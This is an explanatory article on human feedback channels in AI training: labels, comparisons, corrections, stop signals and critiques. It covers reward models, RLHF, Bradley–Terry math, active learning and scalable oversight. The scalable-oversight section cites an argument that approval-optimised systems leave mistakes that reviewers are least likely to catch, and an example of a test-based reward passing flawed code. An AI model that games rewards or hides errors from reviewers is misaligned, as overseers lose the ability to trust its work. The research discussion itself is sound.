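# Human feedback beyond labels in AI training and oversight, and whether its kinds form a hierarchy

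## What a label tells an AI system, and what it leaves out

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people give about an AI system's behaviour, which developers use to train or check the system. The simplest kind is the direct label, in which a person states the right answer to a question or judges a single output on its own, for example as "good" or "bad". People can also say which of two outputs is better (a comparison), do the task themselves as an example (a demonstration), change what the system did (a correction), interrupt the system while it acts (a stop signal), or comment in ordinary language on what is wrong and how to improve it (a critique). Each of these kinds of feedback is a feedback channel, and the person who gives the feedback is the rater.

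Whether feedback channels form a hierarchy depends on what the ranking measures. Researchers often call some channels richer than others, which suggests a ranking with labels at the bottom and critiques at the top, but "richer" can mean several things. A small example shows most of them.

### One program, five messages

A user asks a coding assistant for a program that reads a file of exam marks and prints each student's average, ignoring any exam the student missed. The assistant returns 20 lines of code. Line 14 divides the student's total by the number of exams held instead of the number the student sat. A student who scored 80 and 60 and missed a third exam should get 70, but the program prints 46.7. It prints the right average for a student who missed no exams.

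A rater who labels this program "wrong" gives the system one bit of information. In *Bridging the Gap*, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues treat feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a message. Their simplest case is the direct label, h: X × Y → {0, 1}, where X is the set of requests and Y the set of outputs. From the 0, the system learns that this program was unacceptable for this request. The fault could be in the arithmetic, the file handling or the layout, but the label applies equally to all 20 lines. A finer scale shows how good or bad an output is, but not why. In the paper's example of a numerical score, a system translates a Portuguese sentence so that it calls Portuguese food the worst in the world instead of the best, and the translation receives 0.7.

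Suppose the assistant makes a second attempt, which averages correctly but crashes on an empty file, and the rater prefers it. The rater would label both programs "wrong", so the comparison records a difference that the labels would miss. The system still doesn't learn whether either program is good enough, or what made the second one better.

If the rater instead rewrites line 14 and sends the program back, the system receives a working version along with the broken one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can treat the corrected version as a demonstration to imitate or as the winner of a comparison with the original. Neither use supplies the rater's reason. The same edit is consistent with both a narrow lesson about one variable and a general rule that missing data should not count as zeros.

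A rater in a hurry might only highlight line 14. This identifies which of the 20 lines is wrong but doesn't provide a replacement. Choosing one line out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, compared with one bit for the verdict.

Finally, the rater can write: "Line 14 counts exams the student missed, so some averages come out too low. Divide by the exams sat." This critique identifies the error, its location and its effect, and gives a fix. It also applies to other programs with gaps in their data. But the developer still needs a way to turn the critique into a change in the system, and if the developer reduces it to "bad", the system gets only the one-bit label. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, reports that training methods often reduce critiques to single scores or pairwise preferences and lose part of what the rater conveyed.

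A single label conveys little, but a learning algorithm can learn more from many of them. Given verdicts on thousands of programs that handle absences in different ways, it could work out that the divisor matters. Rating those programs would take far more of the rater's time than stating this in one sentence.

### Reward functions, reward models and RLHF

Much of the theory of feedback concerns the reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how good it is. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring high reward. The usual unit is the trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions from the start of a task to its end, and its reward is the sum of the rewards along it. Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot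 that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to express success in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough approximation tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the rule but not the person. Similarly, a reward for each passed test gives the flawed version of the exam program full marks if no student in the test files missed an exam.

Developers can instead train a reward model, which predicts the reward that humans would assign. In the general form that Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, the developer has outputs xᵢ with feedback yᵢ and chooses the model's parameters φ to minimise

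Σᵢ ℓ(r̂_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ(φ),

where r̂_φ is the predicted reward, ℓ is a penalty for disagreeing with the rater and λ discourages overfitting. The feedback channel enters through ℓ. For direct labels, ℓ can be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's verdict. A model that gave the flawed program a 90% chance of being labelled "right" pays −ln 0.1, about 2.3, when the rater answers "wrong", while a model that gave it a 20% chance pays only 0.22. A critique has no equally obvious ℓ. And even a perfect fit may not settle the matter, because several reward functions can fit the same feedback equally well. This is reward ambiguity, and Casper and colleagues note that it can survive an infinite supply of data.

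Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) joins the two ideas in three steps. Raters give feedback on the system's outputs, developers fit a reward model to the feedback, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the system to score well under the reward model. The reward model saves human time. Christiano and colleagues had in mind systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for anyone to watch. Their raters compared short video clips covering less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest. RLHF has since become a standard way to train chatbots, although some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the feedback directly. With either approach, the training signal records what raters approved of, including anything they approved by mistake.

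### When the rater cannot judge the whole output

So far the rater has known that line 14 is wrong, but a less careful rater might run the program on a class with perfect attendance, see correct averages and label it "right". Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that humans cannot reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) counts labels, reward signals and critiques as possible forms of such supervision, so the term by itself does not imply a preference for any of them.

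People already miss serious errors in the work of today's AI systems. Casper and colleagues cite a study of AI-written summaries in which people missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time, and another in which people overlooked security flaws that coding assistants had introduced. Training can make this worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that when a system is optimised for human approval, its remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their claim rests on argument, not experiment, and concerns AI systems that do safety research, but the reasoning is not specific to research. Rewarding an assistant for programs that look right to raters does not discourage mistakes like the one on line 14.

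The volume of AI output adds to this. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the amount of output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. They also found no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

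Under these conditions, the choice of channel matters because each one requires different knowledge from the rater. An honest "right" requires confidence in all 20 lines. Marking an error requires finding one bad line, and correcting it requires knowing how to write a better one. Raters can sometimes give less informative feedback on questions where they couldn't give more informative feedback. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses "complementary labels", with which an expert rules out one wrong answer. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the heart is not the problem. These labels can be used to calculate a system's accuracy even if nobody knows the right answers, provided each question has K possible answers and the expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the system then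 matches the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1), so the system's accuracy is 1 − (K − 1)m, where m is the share of all questions on which it chooses the ruled-out option. With four options and a share of 10%, the system is 70% accurate.

There are two separate ways to enrich feedback. The human can say more, by writing a critique instead of a verdict, or can be shown more before giving the same short verdict. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides, is the second kind. One debater points to the student whose average came out as 46.7, and the judge checks that single case and answers "wrong". The judge still gives only one bit of feedback, but it is more likely to be correct.

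An experiment by Bowman and colleagues isolates the effect of showing people more information by keeping the answer format the same. Participants answered multiple-choice questions that were too hard for them, either alone or after chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With the assistant, they scored up to 36 percentage points higher than without it, and about 10 points higher than the assistant alone. The numbers are small, with 100 questions and four participants counted in each of two tasks, after the researchers set aside one unusually strong participant per task. Still, the result helps distinguish two kinds of "richer feedback", showing raters more and letting them say more. Letting raters say more has no comparable effect when they have missed the fault, since a careful paragraph about the program's variable names doesn't correct the fault on line 14.

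### How surveys sort the channels

The most detailed classification comes from Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, who reviewed 141 papers and settled on nine dimensions. Applied to two of the messages about the exam program, they look roughly like this:

| Dimension | Possible values | Verdict "wrong" | Rewritten line 14 |
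|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | evaluate, instruct, describe, none | evaluate | instruct |
| Expression | explicit, implicit | explicit | explicit |
| Engagement (volunteered or requested) | proactive, reactive | either | either |
| Relation to other outputs | absolute, relative | absolute | relative |
| Content level | instance, feature, meta-level | instance | instance |
| Target | observed, hypothetical | observed | observed |
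| Granularity in time | step, segment, episode, entire behaviour | episode | step |
| Size of choice set | binary, discrete, infinite | binary | practically infinite |
| Exclusivity | only source of feedback, one of several | either | usually one of several |

Few of these dimensions run from less to more. Choice sets can be ordered by size and granularity by fineness, but there is no scale that ranks "relative" above "absolute". Even the size of the choice set is a poor basis for ranking feedback. Metz and colleagues put a rater's gaze in the infinite class, above a deliberate "wrong", although people don't direct their gaze to teach anyone and its meaning is much harder to work out. When one channel ranks above another on one dimension and below it on a second, the dimensions together give at most a partial order, in which some pairs cannot be ranked.

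Kaufmann and colleagues adapted their six attributes from an earlier version of the same framework, so the agreement between the two surveys is not independent evidence. They also group eleven classes of feedback by role. Seven are primary, meaning that each can train a reward model alone: good-or-bad verdicts (the direct label in the exam example, which both surveys call "critique"), comparisons, judgements of progress within one trajectory, rough reward functions, facial reactions and gestures, improvements to the system's behaviour, and natural language. Stop signals and hints about which parts of a scene matter are supplementary. The other two only help a model to learn useful features before it learns rewards. The grouping reflects what each class can do alone and is not a ranking. An emergency stop is not primary, although a grimace is, chiefly because stops are rare and each one conveys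 little.

The August 2026 survey first classifies feedback for language models by form. Feedback can be ordinal (an order among outputs), cardinal (a score) or linguistic, and linguistic feedback can either supply a better output or describe what to change. Separately from form, feedback varies in its source, its granularity and whether it covers a single reply or a longer interaction. The same preference between two programs may come from a paid rater, another AI model or the logs of ordinary users, and it may concern the finished program or one step in writing it. Despite this variety, most large training pipelines still rely mainly on choices between two outputs.

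### Four things "hierarchy" could mean

The surveys describe dimensions along which feedback varies but don't rank the channels, so any ranking needs a stated criterion. One criterion is how much ambiguity about the reward would remain if a rater who never errs answered every possible query in a channel. The less ambiguity remains, the higher the channel ranks. Unlimited verdicts would sort all programs into right and wrong but wouldn't show which of two right programs the rater prefers, while unlimited comparisons would order the programs without showing which ones are acceptable.

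Raters have limited time, which suggests ranking feedback channels by how much the system learns from each query or each minute of work. The number of possible messages sets only an upper limit on this. Marking one line out of 20 can convey 4.3 bits, for example, but marking the wrong line by mistake misleads the system.

Kinds of feedback can also be ranked by how difficult a question they let a human supervise. Debate might rank high on this measure even though the human's message is only one bit, so this ranking need not match either of the others. There is little evidence so far. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses debate alongside the checking of single reasoning steps and recursive reward modelling, in which trained evaluators do part of the judging under supervision that ultimately comes from people. Each method shifts the burden of evaluation, and the paper calls it premature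 to rank them for AI agents in production.

"Hierarchy" can also mean that one kind of feedback supports another, without implying that either is better. Developers often start training a reward model on demonstrations, then refine it with comparisons. A critique from one rater can help another give a correct label. The stop signal is too sparse to train a reward model by itself, but it can supplement other feedback.

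## Comparisons: what choosing between two outputs adds to labels

People often find it easier to compare two outputs than to judge one alone. In an example from the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a rater doesn't know whether an answer deserves a reward of 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently choose the more accurate of two answers. To train on such choices, developers need a rule that links the choices to rewards.

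### From rewards to preferences

Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a reward r and assumes that a rater prefers output A to output B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the rater prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that a rater forms a slightly random impression of each output and picks the one that seems better, with specific assumptions about the randomness.

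Adding 10 to both rewards gives A 12 and B 11, but the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. Because the probability depends only on the difference, the scores have no definite values until someone adds a further condition. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes them sum to zero, a convention that conveys nothing about quality. The rater's choice between the two exam programs therefore left open whether either was good enough, since rewards of 2 and 1 fit that choice exactly as well as rewards of −8 and −9.

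Labels would settle that question, but they can't separate outputs that all receive the same label. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) constructs a case in which a system has to locate the centre of a bell curve from samples that all earn a positive label. The labels add nothing, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. A comparison shows which of two samples lies nearer the centre. With comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, so a hundred times as much data cuts it about a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

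### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

To fit a reward model, a developer collects pairs of outputs for the same request and records which one the rater preferred. If y_w is the preferred output and y_l the other, the developer adjusts the model to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

This is logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred program one point higher and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower. Each training step raises the preferred program's score relative to the other's in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

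If raters only compare outputs for the same request, the scores for each request have their own arbitrary zero, so a score of 5 on one request and 3 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't limit comparisons to a single request. Comparing answers to different requests would put them on a common scale, and the paper shows that such pairs differ more in reward on average. That should make the choices more reliable, although a rater may struggle to decide whether a good poem is better than a passable tax calculation.

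The fitting procedure produces scores even when no reward function matches the raters' choices. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each figure implies a reward difference of 1, so A's reward exceeds C's by 2 and raters should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of rewards reproduces all three figures. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general test: the log odds must sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. Raters who pay more attention to some pairs than to others generally fail this test, and the fitted scores can then reverse the order the raters would choose after careful thought. Raters can also pass the test without judging carefully, because a steady bias towards short answers fits the model perfectly.

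Developers can give the reward scale a zero point, which comparisons alone lack, by letting the rater reject both outputs. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, set the reward of rejection to zero, so an output's reward becomes the logarithm of the odds that a rater would choose it over rejection. A positive reward means that acceptance is more likely than not. The zero point matters when a system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score, because even that answer may be bad.

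Rho and Lee tested the idea in a simulation where a small language model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier with added noise acted as the rater. As the number of texts generated (N) rose from 1 to 32, the number of unacceptable texts that the reward model scored above zero rose from 104 to 210, because choosing the highest of many scores favours texts that the model overrates. Requiring a higher score as N grew, and generating the texts in two batches of 16, cut the number to 63. The anchored zero did not prevent these errors by itself, but it let the researchers set a stricter standard. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset of comparisons, could already answer that neither response was valid, but Rho and Lee note that its developers removed those cases before training.

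### Rankings and ratings of strength

A rater who ranks k outputs makes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons at once, so ranking four programs gives six. These comparisons overlap, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Four programs have 24 possible orders, so the ranking conveys at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, instead of the six bits that six independent comparisons could convey.

Raters can also state how much better one output is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, reports that developers most commonly keep only which output won. Meta used the size of the preference when training the reward model for its Llama 2 language models. It subtracted a margin m from the difference between the winner's reward, r(y_w), and the loser's, r(y_l), which makes the loss −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l) − m). If the winner is rated 5 and the loser 2, the margin is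 3, and the reward model must score the winner well over 3 points above the loser to bring the loss close to zero. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit diminished at larger scale.

A margin can penalise a model even when it ranks the two outputs correctly. With a predicted difference of 1 and a margin of 3, for example, the loss is 2.13. *HelpSteer2-Preference* instead multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, which gives 0.94 in the same case. This gives strong preferences more weight, and the paper argues that they deserve it because raters make more mistakes when the difference is slight.

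Both methods require the developer to decide in advance how many points "much better" is worth. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns this from the data. It divides the range of reward differences into bands, one for each level of strength, and fits the boundaries between bands together with the rewards. On 448 held-out pairs with seven possible levels, it predicted the rater's exact answer 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted bands afterwards to reward models trained with the older methods, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%.

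The ratings also helped the model pick the better answer. In one setup, the model made 282 errors on a standard benchmark when trained with the ratings, compared with 433 after ordinary Bradley–Terry training on the same pairs. The advantage over other ways of using preference strength was less consistent. The best version of the method had the highest overall score in seven of the twelve combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark tested.

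Numerical ratings depend on raters using the scale consistently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids numbers by asking which of two preferences is stronger. The predicted reward difference in the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one.

### How many labels comparisons can replace

Suppose a developer has 1,024 programs that can be ranked on a single scale of quality, with a cut-off somewhere between good and bad. If the developer already knows the ranking, about ten labels are enough to find the cut-off. The rater labels the middle program, which settles one half of the list, and then repeats the process on the other half. Each label halves the number of candidates, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

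If the order is unknown, the rater can find it by comparing pairs. Sorting 1,024 programs takes roughly 9,000 comparisons, and the number grows as n log n. The rater still has to give the ten labels, which no number of comparisons can replace, because the sorted list would be the same if all the programs were good, if none were, or if the cut-off lay anywhere in between.

This procedure saves about 1,000 labels but requires 9,000 comparisons, so it is worthwhile only if a label costs at least about nine times as much as a comparison. Labels can cost that much more. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of materials science, where a label may require an expensive experiment but an expert can quickly say which of two sets of conditions is more promising.

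Cui and Sato (2020), in *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries*, object that a full sort solves a harder problem than the developer needs to solve. They have raters say which of two items is more uncertain, meaning closer to the cut-off. A few of the most borderline items then stand in for the cut-off, and raters compare every other item with those. The method needs no labels and, for long lists, fewer comparisons than sorting. But a rater who can tell which item is more borderline must already have some idea of where the cut-off lies, so the rater still has to provide the information that labels supplied.

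Comparisons can reduce the number of questions much further when the developer can describe each item by a set of numbers. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) treats the items as n points in d-dimensional space, with a flat boundary (a line, in two dimensions) between the good and the bad ones. The region on either side of the boundary is a half-space. The learning algorithm is given the points' positions but not the boundary. It chooses each question based on earlier answers, and can ask either for a point's label or which of two points lies further towards the good side.

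With labels alone, this can take n questions even in two dimensions. If the points form a circle, a line can cut off any one of them from the rest. After 1,023 labels of "good", the last point could still be bad. Comparisons remove the difficulty in two dimensions, using the following steps:

1. The algorithm picks 30 points at random and asks for their labels.
2. It uses at most 30 comparisons to find the good point nearest the boundary, q, and the bad point nearest the boundary.
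3. It takes the two neighbours of q on the outline of the good points, p and r. Both lie at least as far into the good side as q, so moving from q in the direction of p or r never brings a point closer to the bad side. Every point that such moves can reach must be good.
4. It reasons in the same way about the bad points, then repeats the procedure on the points whose labels are still unknown.

In each round, the chance of settling at least half of the remaining points is at least one half. A million points therefore need about 40 rounds on average, or 2,400 questions if every round uses the maximum of 60. For 1,024 points, the same calculation gives 1,200 questions, which is more than the number of points, so the guarantee is useful only for large collections.

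The guarantee fails in three or more dimensions. Kane and colleagues construct sets of n points in which any single point could be the only bad one, and every comparison has the same answer whichever point is bad. Comparisons therefore don't help find the bad point, and the algorithm needs on the order of n questions.

Two conditions rule out such arrangements. One is a large margin, meaning that no point lies very close to the boundary relative to the spread of the points. If the points lie within a distance ρ of the origin and at least γ from the boundary, the number of questions grows roughly as d · log(ρ/γ) · log n. The other is that each point has a short description. If B bits are enough to describe any point, the number of questions grows roughly as B · log n. For the 2^N points that N yes-or-no features can describe, this is about N² questions, apart from smaller logarithmic factors,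 whereas learning from labels alone can require all 2^N labels. If the number of dimensions grows with the number of points, a large margin doesn't help, and the worst case is again of order n.

### The inference dimension

Kane and colleagues explain these results with a number called the inference dimension. It is the smallest k such that, in any group of k items, at least one item's label follows from the answers to all questions about the others. For items on a line with a single cut-off, k is 3. If all three items have the same label, the middle one's label follows from the outer two. Otherwise the middle item shares its label with one neighbour, whose label follows from the other two. If comparisons are allowed, k is 5 for points in a plane. In three dimensions it is infinite unless the points satisfy an extra condition, such as a large margin.

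If the inference dimension k is small, a few answers determine many labels. The algorithm needs at most on the order of k · log k · log n questions to label n items, and some groups of k items require on the order of k questions. If k is infinite, the number of questions can't be kept logarithmic in n in the worst case.

Real data are rarely arranged to defeat an algorithm. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2020) shows that in the average case, comparisons again give an exponential reduction in questions, in any number of dimensions d, for a broad family of distributions that includes bell curves. To reach an error rate ε, the paper's method needs a number of questions that grows roughly as d · log(1/ε). The paper also proves that this reduction requires both comparisons and an algorithm that can choose its questions. If the algorithm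 gets labels and comparisons for randomly drawn examples, the number of examples still grows at least as 1/ε. At an error rate of 0.1%, 1/ε is 1,000 and log₂(1/ε) is about 10. A developer who collects a large batch of comparisons without letting the algorithm choose them therefore can't count on the exponential reduction.

A different kind of question can avoid the three-dimensional barrier. In *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos (2024) let the algorithm ask whether all items in some region have the same given label, for example whether every program that counts missed exams as zeros is wrong. With suitable regions, the number of questions is again logarithmic in n, but a rater has to know much more to answer one than to compare two programs. Kane and colleagues warned that although an algorithm that can ask any yes-or-no question could halve the possibilities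 every time, human raters couldn't answer many of the questions.

### Noisy answers

These savings assume that raters are always right. Human comparisons can even be circular, with a rater preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu and colleagues sort the items anyway, cut the sorted list into groups, label a few items from each group and give the whole group the majority label. The number of labels needed then depends on how hard it is to find a cut-off on a line, however complicated the real boundary is. In one of the noise models they study, the total number of answers, counting both labels and comparisons, is about the same as with labels alone, so the gain again depends on comparisons being easier to collect than labels. Comparison errors must also be rare. For a final error rate of 10%, the method tolerates wrong answers in about 1% of comparisons, up to a constant factor.

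Whether comparisons still give the logarithmic saving when raters make mistakes depends on where those mistakes occur. In *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) first assume that every answer is right with a probability of at least ½ + λ, for some fixed λ above zero. The number of questions then grows only with powers of log(1/ε), although their bound also contains the factor 1/λ¹⁰, which is very large when raters are unreliable. They then assume that answers approach a coin toss as two items become more alike, or as one item approaches the cut-off. Under this assumption, they prove that the number of questions can grow as a power of 1/ε. Comparisons here mainly add reliability, since the learned classifier can answer "I don't know" and, with high probability, makes no mistakes on the items it does classify.

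Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to learn from comparisons, belong in the harder case. When the reward difference Δ is small, they choose the better output with probability about ½ + Δ/4, which approaches ½ as the outputs become equally good. The exponential saving is not guaranteed for these raters, because the lower bound is of order 1/ε if labels near the cut-off are equally unreliable.

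### Comparing possible answers

Raters can also compare possible labels for the same item. Choosing the most accurate of ten descriptions of a fault may require keeping all ten in mind. A knockout tournament finds the best of k labels with k − 1 comparisons, here nine, because each comparison eliminates one label. *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (Yona, Moran and colleagues, 2022) shows that a system that chooses its own questions can sometimes use fewer, because it needs to compare only labels that share a boundary, meaning that a small change in the item could change the best label from one to the other. If the labels are successive ranges along a line, each has at most two neighbours, so most pairs never need comparing.

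The benefit can disappear when the system can't choose its questions. For classes arranged along a line, Yona and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all k labels for every example may not reduce the number of examples needed. The useful examples lie near the boundaries between classes, and the best label alone is enough to locate those boundaries.

### What raters compare when they see only part of a trajectory

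When a system acts over many steps, raters often compare short clips, as in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. The usual model of their choices applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the total reward within each clip, but raters may also consider what they expect to happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In clip A it takes one step left, away from the treasure, while in clip B it takes two steps towards it. Clip A has the higher total reward, −1 compared with −2, but most people would choose B. A rater who believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, might sensibly choose A.

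An earlier proposal scores each action against the best one available. This takes the future into account but assumes the rater knows which action is best. If the rater wrongly believes the grid wraps around, a system with the correct layout will infer that the rater values the left edge for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by the reward within it plus V(s), the rater's estimate of the reward still to come from its final state s. The system learns the reward function and V together. The mistaken belief about the grid then ends up in V, and the reward function still favours reaching the treasure. In chess, a rater may prefer clips in which a player captures the queen. The system can attribute this preference to the belief that the capture helps to win, so it doesn't learn to value captures in themselves. The method also recovers the right goals if raters judge only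 the reward within the clip, whereas a system that assumes they do so generally learns the wrong goals if they are looking ahead.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that any reward function and V that reproduce all of the rater's choices between clips also give the right goals. They assume that the rater's preferences over complete futures fit some reward function, and that the rater chooses between clips by imagining how each would continue. They also assume that the imagined continuations settle into the same long-run pattern whatever happened in the clip, which excludes a rater who thinks one of the clips leaves the robot permanently broken.

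## Demonstrations, corrections and stop signals

A rater who compares two clips chooses between options the system has presented. People also guide systems without being offered options, by doing the task themselves, pushing a robot's arm aside, rewriting a sentence or hitting the off switch. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these acts as choices. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so switching it off is evidence about what they want.

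### Feedback as a choice

The model needs an option set, a mapping and a rationality parameter. The option set C contains everything the person could have done, whether or not anyone listed it. The mapping ψ assigns a trajectory to each option, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a push or a button press. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks options with high reward. If the person's reward function is r, they pick option c* with probability

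P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))),

where the sum runs over every option c in C. Each extra point of reward multiplies an option's odds against another by e^β, which is 2.7 when β is 1 and 148 when β is 5. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, they almost always pick the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by assuming that people settle for "good enough". Suppose a developer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount ε. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning it adds the fewest further assumptions. Each ε corresponds to one β, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. This argument supports using the formula as a default, but it isn't evidence that people behave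 this way.

The system learns from feedback by applying Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the person's choice under that function, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the person never errs, this leaves only the reward functions that score the chosen option at least as high as every other.

### What each channel is a choice between

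For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have produced, and each maps to itself. The demonstration is therefore evidence that this trajectory is better than every alternative. The sum in the formula covers so many trajectories that developers usually have to approximate it. If the environment involves chance, the person can't pick a whole trajectory in advance, so *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) treats a demonstration as a series of choices between single actions.

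In its simplest form, a correction is a choice between the system's original trajectory and the changed one. Jeon and colleagues describe a stronger version for robot arms, in which the options are all the pushes the person could have given at that moment. Each push corresponds to the original trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position. The person is then taken to prefer the trajectory from the chosen push to those from all the other pushes, as well as to the original.

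A person with a stop button chooses between pressing it and doing nothing. Doing nothing corresponds to the trajectory the robot was about to follow, and pressing the button to the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still. Pressing it is evidence that stopping is better than continuing, but it doesn't show what the robot should have done instead.

Direct labels also fit the model, though less simply. People tend to praise or punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues map "bad" to the trajectory the rater expected, which the system may never have observed.

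When nobody lists the options, the developer has to guess them. Suppose a rater demonstrates a long route because they don't know a shorter one exists. A system that includes the shorter route among the options will infer that the rater dislikes it.

### A worked example

A robot stands in the bottom-left square of a grid with two rows and three columns. Its goal is the bottom-right square, and a rug covers the square between them. The direct route takes two moves and crosses the rug. The detour through the top row takes four. Each move costs 1 point and standing still costs nothing. The robot considers three reward functions, which it thinks equally likely:

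| Reward function | Value of goal | Cost of rug | Direct route | Detour | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rug | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Delicate rug | 5 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worthless goal | 0 | 4 | −6 | −4 | 0 |

The rater, who has β = 1, first steers the robot along the detour as a demonstration. Later the robot plans the direct route, and the rater changes the plan to the detour. On a third occasion the robot is about to step onto the rug, and the rater presses stop before it leaves the first square.

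If the rug is delicate, the demonstration has probability e¹/(e⁻¹ + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.67. The correction leaves out standing still, so its probability is e¹/(e¹ + e⁻¹), or 0.88. For the stop, the probability is e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The same calculation for the other reward functions gives:

| Reward function | Demonstration | Correction | Stop | Belief after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rug | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
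| Delicate rug | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 96.3% |
| Worthless goal | 0.02 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 3.5% |

The last column comes from multiplying the three probabilities in each row and rescaling. The correction doesn't help us tell whether the rug is delicate or the goal is worthless, because both routes end at the goal. The demonstration is evidence against a worthless goal, since a rater who saw no value in the goal would probably have stayed put. The stop is slightly misleading, because halting means giving up the goal, which makes it more likely that the goal is worthless.

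### What silence tells the system

Suppose the robot had crossed the rug while the rater watched with a hand on the button but did not press it. The probability of the rater not pressing it is 0.95 if the rug is harmless, 0.27 if it is delicate and 0.002 if the goal is worthless. If these three possibilities start out equally likely, seeing that the rater did not press the button raises the probability that the rug is harmless from 33% to 78%.

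This inference requires that the rater could have acted. If the rater had left the room, doing nothing was the only option, so its probability is 1 under every reward function and the robot can learn nothing from it. A system that can't tell an attentive rater from an absent one will infer approval even when no one is there.

Over a long trajectory, silence adds up. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, give the rater a chance of pressing stop at every step,

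h = 1 − exp(−λD),

where D measures how far the robot's actions so far have fallen short of the best ones available. Older mistakes can count for less. The parameter λ is the rater's strictness. When λD is 1, the rater presses with probability 0.63 and stays silent with probability 0.37. Three such steps in a row pass in silence only 5% of the time, so a system that observes three silent steps has reason to think the robot was doing better than that. A stop at the tenth step counts as nine silences followed by a press.

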